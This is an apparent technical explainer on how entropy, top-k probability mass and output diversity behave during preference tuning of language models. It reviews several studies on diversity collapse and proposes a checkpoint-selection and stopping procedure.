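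### Entropy that rises and then falls

As the earlier three-token example showed, entropy rises while the chosen token loses its lead, then falls once another token dominates. Shi and colleagues argue that the rise helps because the model picks good alternatives more often, but that by the time entropy falls, the model favours tokens people would not prefer. The distinct n-gram score across prompts keeps rising while entropy falls, so it can't be used to detect this problem.

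In their DPO and IPO runs, the turning points of entropy often coincided with those of win probability, including when they added a likelihood loss to IPO. With the 35B model on the private dataset, entropy dropped clearly after 500 steps in one DPO setting and one IPO setting, and win probability also declined. With the 7B model on the same dataset, the runs with very low entropy also did badly, but win probability improved again once entropy started to recover. This recovery supports the link between the two measurements, but a developer who had stopped training at the first fall in entropy would have missed it.

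The evidence for the mechanism is less direct, because entropy doesn't depend on which token the model ranks first. If the explanation is right, the share of chosen tokens that the model ranks first should be falling when entropy changes direction.

### Shrinking top-k mass

With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising while the total probability of the top ten tokens fell. Shi and colleagues link this to more random text, including unwanted switches between languages.

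Even a small loss of probability mass from the top ten tokens can matter in a long response. If these tokens hold 99.9% of the probability at every position, a 200-token response sampled at a temperature of 1 has an 18% chance of containing a token from outside the top ten. If they hold 99%, the chance is 87%.

The drop in the top ten tokens' total probability doesn't easily explain the lower win probabilities in the experiment, though. Responses were sampled with a top-p of 0.75, which excludes every token outside the top ten unless those ten hold less than 75% of the probability. They may have held less than that at some positions, which an average would hide. Otherwise, the drop was probably a symptom of a wider change in the model, not the direct cause of worse responses.

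Top-k mass also has less evidence behind it than entropy. It did not fall in any of the three additional sets of runs, two of which included the hinge loss, so the support for it comes from one model on one dataset.

Some requests can cause false alarms because they call for a broad spread of probability. Shi and colleagues give the example of asking for a random number between 0 and 10. If each of the eleven numbers is one token and all are equally likely, the top ten tokens hold only 91% of the probability, even though the model is doing what the user asked.

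### Turning a warning sign into a stopping rule

Shi and colleagues suggest stopping once entropy falls below a threshold, but they don't give a value. A fixed threshold may also miss the turning point. Suppose entropy in one run starts at 1.2 bits, peaks at 1.6 and falls to 1.1, while in another it starts at 0.9 and is still rising. A threshold of 1.0 would never stop the first run and would stop the second immediately. Comparing entropy with its peak in the same run avoids this problem. Developers can only recognise the peak afterwards, so they have to save checkpoints and go back to an earlier one.

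The paper calls the two signs strong predictors of declining performance, but it doesn't report how often the turning points coincided or how close together they were. In a run of 1,950 steps, two turning points placed at random would fall within 200 steps of each other about 19% of the time, and more often if both tended to occur near the middle. The peak in win probability is also uncertain, because each measurement has a sampling margin of error of a few percentage points.

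A convincing test would fix the entropy rule in advance and apply it to new runs, preferably with a different model family and judge. The researcher would measure, on fresh prompts, how far the checkpoint picked by the rule falls short of the run's best checkpoint, then do the same for two simpler rules: stopping every run at the same step, and picking the checkpoint with the highest win rate on a small set of prompts. The entropy rule would be useful if it lost 1 point on average and a fixed step lost 3, but it would add nothing if both lost 1. Shi and colleagues recorded win probability throughout training but did not report such a comparison.

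### Evidence that preference tuning reduces diversity

Shi and colleagues found that, for each loss, runs with a lower chosen likelihood tended to produce more varied text across prompts. Early in training, more varied text went with a higher win probability. These findings seem to conflict with several studies in which preference tuning made models' output less varied.

An influential early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models that summarised Reddit posts. It measured per-input and cross-input diversity with the sampling protocol that Karouzos and colleagues later adopted.

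Reinforcement learning greatly reduced per-input diversity in wording and meaning, but reduced cross-input diversity only slightly. GPT-4 still preferred the summaries from reinforcement learning. A stronger penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model lowered per-input diversity further and made the summaries worse. In initial tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect that their measures work poorly on long responses and that differences in length confounded the comparison.

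Karouzos and colleagues found a more severe loss when they trained on synthetic data, a method called pseudo-labelling. A larger model wrote a new summary of each news article, which became the preferred response, and the original became the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries gave Llama 3.1 8B a win rate of 83.37% on news, the highest in the main comparison of methods.

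| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Win rate on news | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries | 36.1% | 0.46 |
| The same, followed by DPO on Reddit preferences | 58.1% | 0.24 |
| Synthetic news data, without reinforcement learning | 78.5% to 83.4% | 0.07 to 0.08 |
| Synthetic news data, with reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.2% | 0.25 |

GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores groups of the model's own responses, came within about three points of the best win rate in the table, and its responses had more than three times the semantic diversity of the top model's. The win rates do not measure this difference in diversity.

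Supervised fine-tuning on a tenth of the synthetic data gave a win rate of 83.68%, so most of the data added nothing to that score. The comparison covers only win rates, so it doesn't show whether training on less data would have preserved more diversity.

### How far the measures explain the conflict

Per-input and cross-input diversity can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives one fixed answer to a question about eggs, another to a question about tax and a third to a question about Senegal. The answers share few words, so cross-input diversity is high. Per-input diversity is zero, because the model never varies its answer to the same question.

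The early rise in entropy is harder to reconcile with the other studies, because Shi and colleagues use entropy as a substitute for per-input diversity. The explanation may be that entropy depends on which text a developer measures it on. Suppose that, after training, the model starts its answer to the egg question with "About" 95% of the time and with "Ten" 2% of the time. After "About", it almost always writes "twelve", but after "Ten", it gives three continuations equal probability. Over the first two tokens, average entropy is about 0.96 bits along the chosen response, "Ten minutes", but only 0.24 bits along the model's usual answer. Entropy is higher along the chosen response because the model is uncertain how to continue text it rarely writes, even though its own samples are nearly identical.

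Two other papers support distinguishing uncertainty about tokens from variety among responses. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), supervised fine-tuning made a mathematics model's text branch more at the token level but made its answers less diverse. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two kinds of diversity differently.

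Response length also affects entropy. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimate the effective number of plausible next steps and find that it often falls as a response goes on. So if training makes responses longer, the average entropy of the model's own text could fall even if its uncertainty at each position stays the same. Measuring entropy on a fixed set of chosen responses avoids this problem but has the drawback shown by the egg example.

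A third difference is between diversity of wording and diversity of meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared an untuned model with its tuned version on creative writing. The tuned model used more varied wording (its length-adjusted distinct n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but told more similar stories (semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20). Shi and colleagues measured only wording across prompts, so their rising scores don't show that the content became more varied.

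These differences explain much but not all of the conflict. Shi and colleagues found that cross-input diversity in wording rose during training, while Kirk and colleagues found that it was slightly lower after reinforcement learning, although both used the same length-adjusted score. Their training methods, starting models, tasks and decoding settings all differed. Measuring every kind of diversity at the same checkpoints of one run would show how much of the disagreement remains.

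### Where diversity falls, and whether it has to

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* traced the loss of diversity through Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from each training stage. The Think version learned to reason from examples written by two other models, while the Instruct version learned from a broader set of sources. The table shows changes in semantic diversity as a percentage of the untuned model's level, averaged over 15 tasks.

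| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining diversity | 38 | 34 |

DPO barely changed the diversity of Think's outputs, probably because fine-tuning had already removed most of it. A developer who recorded diversity only during DPO would conclude that this model had no diversity problem. Comparing Think with Instruct doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model.

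Some loss of diversity is an improvement, since a better model makes fewer mistakes and mistakes vary. To separate this from a loss of variety among correct answers, the same study also measured diversity among correct responses only. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all the lost variety had come from wrong answers. On IFEval, the test of explicit instructions, 83% of the loss remained.

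Fine-tuning does not have to reduce diversity. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four small models on human answers to three opinion surveys. They divided the probability that two of a model's answers match by the probability that two people's answers match, so a ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey.

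Fine-tuning on a small dataset could move a model further from the human level. The fourth model started closest to that level, but its ratio rose as high as 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. On programming problems, two of the four models initially wrote more varied solutions than human programmers did, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap. With C as the probability that two answers match, p as the human distribution and q as the model's,

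|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

A model that imitates the human distribution closely enough must therefore have a similar level of variety.

This result does not apply to preference tuning, which has a different aim. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, but one has a reward 1 point higher. If β is 1, the formula behind DPO gives the better answer a probability of 0.73, which raises the chance that two sampled answers match from 0.50 to 0.61. If β is 0.1, the model gives the better answer more than 99.9% of the time. More preference data would bring the model closer to that narrow distribution rather than restore its variety.

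### Why a win rate can't detect repetition

A judge that sees one response per prompt can't measure how varied the model's responses are. Suppose a model has three equally good answers to a prompt, each with a win probability of 0.6. Its expected score is 60% whether it uses all three or repeats one every time. Sampling 16 answers and judging each separately wouldn't help, because the expected average would still be 60% in both cases.

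Repetition can raise the win rate. If three possible answers to a prompt have win probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, a model that gives each equally often has a win rate of 60%, while a model that always gives the best one has a win rate of 80%. On creative writing, both final Olmo models beat the untuned model in more than 97% of comparisons, although their semantic diversity was 63% lower.

The judge can't detect repetition across prompts either. Karouzos and colleagues note that each summary that opened with "The article discusses" was fluent and well organised, so a judge reading one article's summaries at a time couldn't see the pattern. To catch it, an evaluator has to show the judge responses to several prompts together or measure diversity separately.

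This limitation matters most when users or developers want several attempts at a task. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning on a set of mathematics problems. The most heavily trained checkpoint solved 15.8% of the problems on a single attempt, and a moderately trained one solved 15.2%. With repeated attempts, they solved 27.0% and 30.5% respectively. Choosing by single responses would therefore have favoured the checkpoint that gained less from repeated attempts. That checkpoint also had lower average token entropy, at 0.024 compared with 0.184.

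### A stopping procedure

A developer can use the warning signs to decide when to measure the win rate, then base the decision to stop on that result and on direct measures of diversity. The intervals below are untested starting points for a run of about 1,950 steps.

1. Hold out preference pairs for the training log, prompts for choosing a checkpoint and separate prompts for a final test. Measure the reference model's diversity before preference tuning starts, since earlier training may already have reduced it.
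2. Set a minimum level of diversity for the intended use. A story-writing model needs more than one that answers factual questions. If several human responses to each prompt are available, their variety can serve as a guide.
3. Every 50 steps, save a checkpoint and log top-k entropy, top-k mass, chosen likelihood and the share of chosen tokens that the model ranks first. Use the same chosen responses each time.
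4. Measure the win rate against the reference model every 400 steps and at the end, whatever the log shows. If entropy stays below its peak for three readings in a row, also test the checkpoint at the peak and those 100 steps before and after it. Do the same around the point where top-k mass starts a steady fall.
5. At each checkpoint with a win rate, sample 16 responses to each of 100 prompts at a temperature of 1. Measure their semantic diversity, and count phrases that recur across prompts.
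6. Stop when two scheduled win rates in a row are clearly below the best so far in a prompt-by-prompt comparison. A single low result may be chance or a temporary dip.
7. Among the checkpoints that meet the diversity minimum, choose the earliest one whose win rate is not clearly below the best. Test it on the final prompts, with human labels on a random sample of the pairs.

Five scheduled measurements and three extra ones, each using 433 prompts, take 3,464 comparisons in total, about a fifth of the 16,887 needed to judge all 39 checkpoints. If the extra measurements have never led to a better choice of checkpoint after several runs, the scheduled ones are enough.
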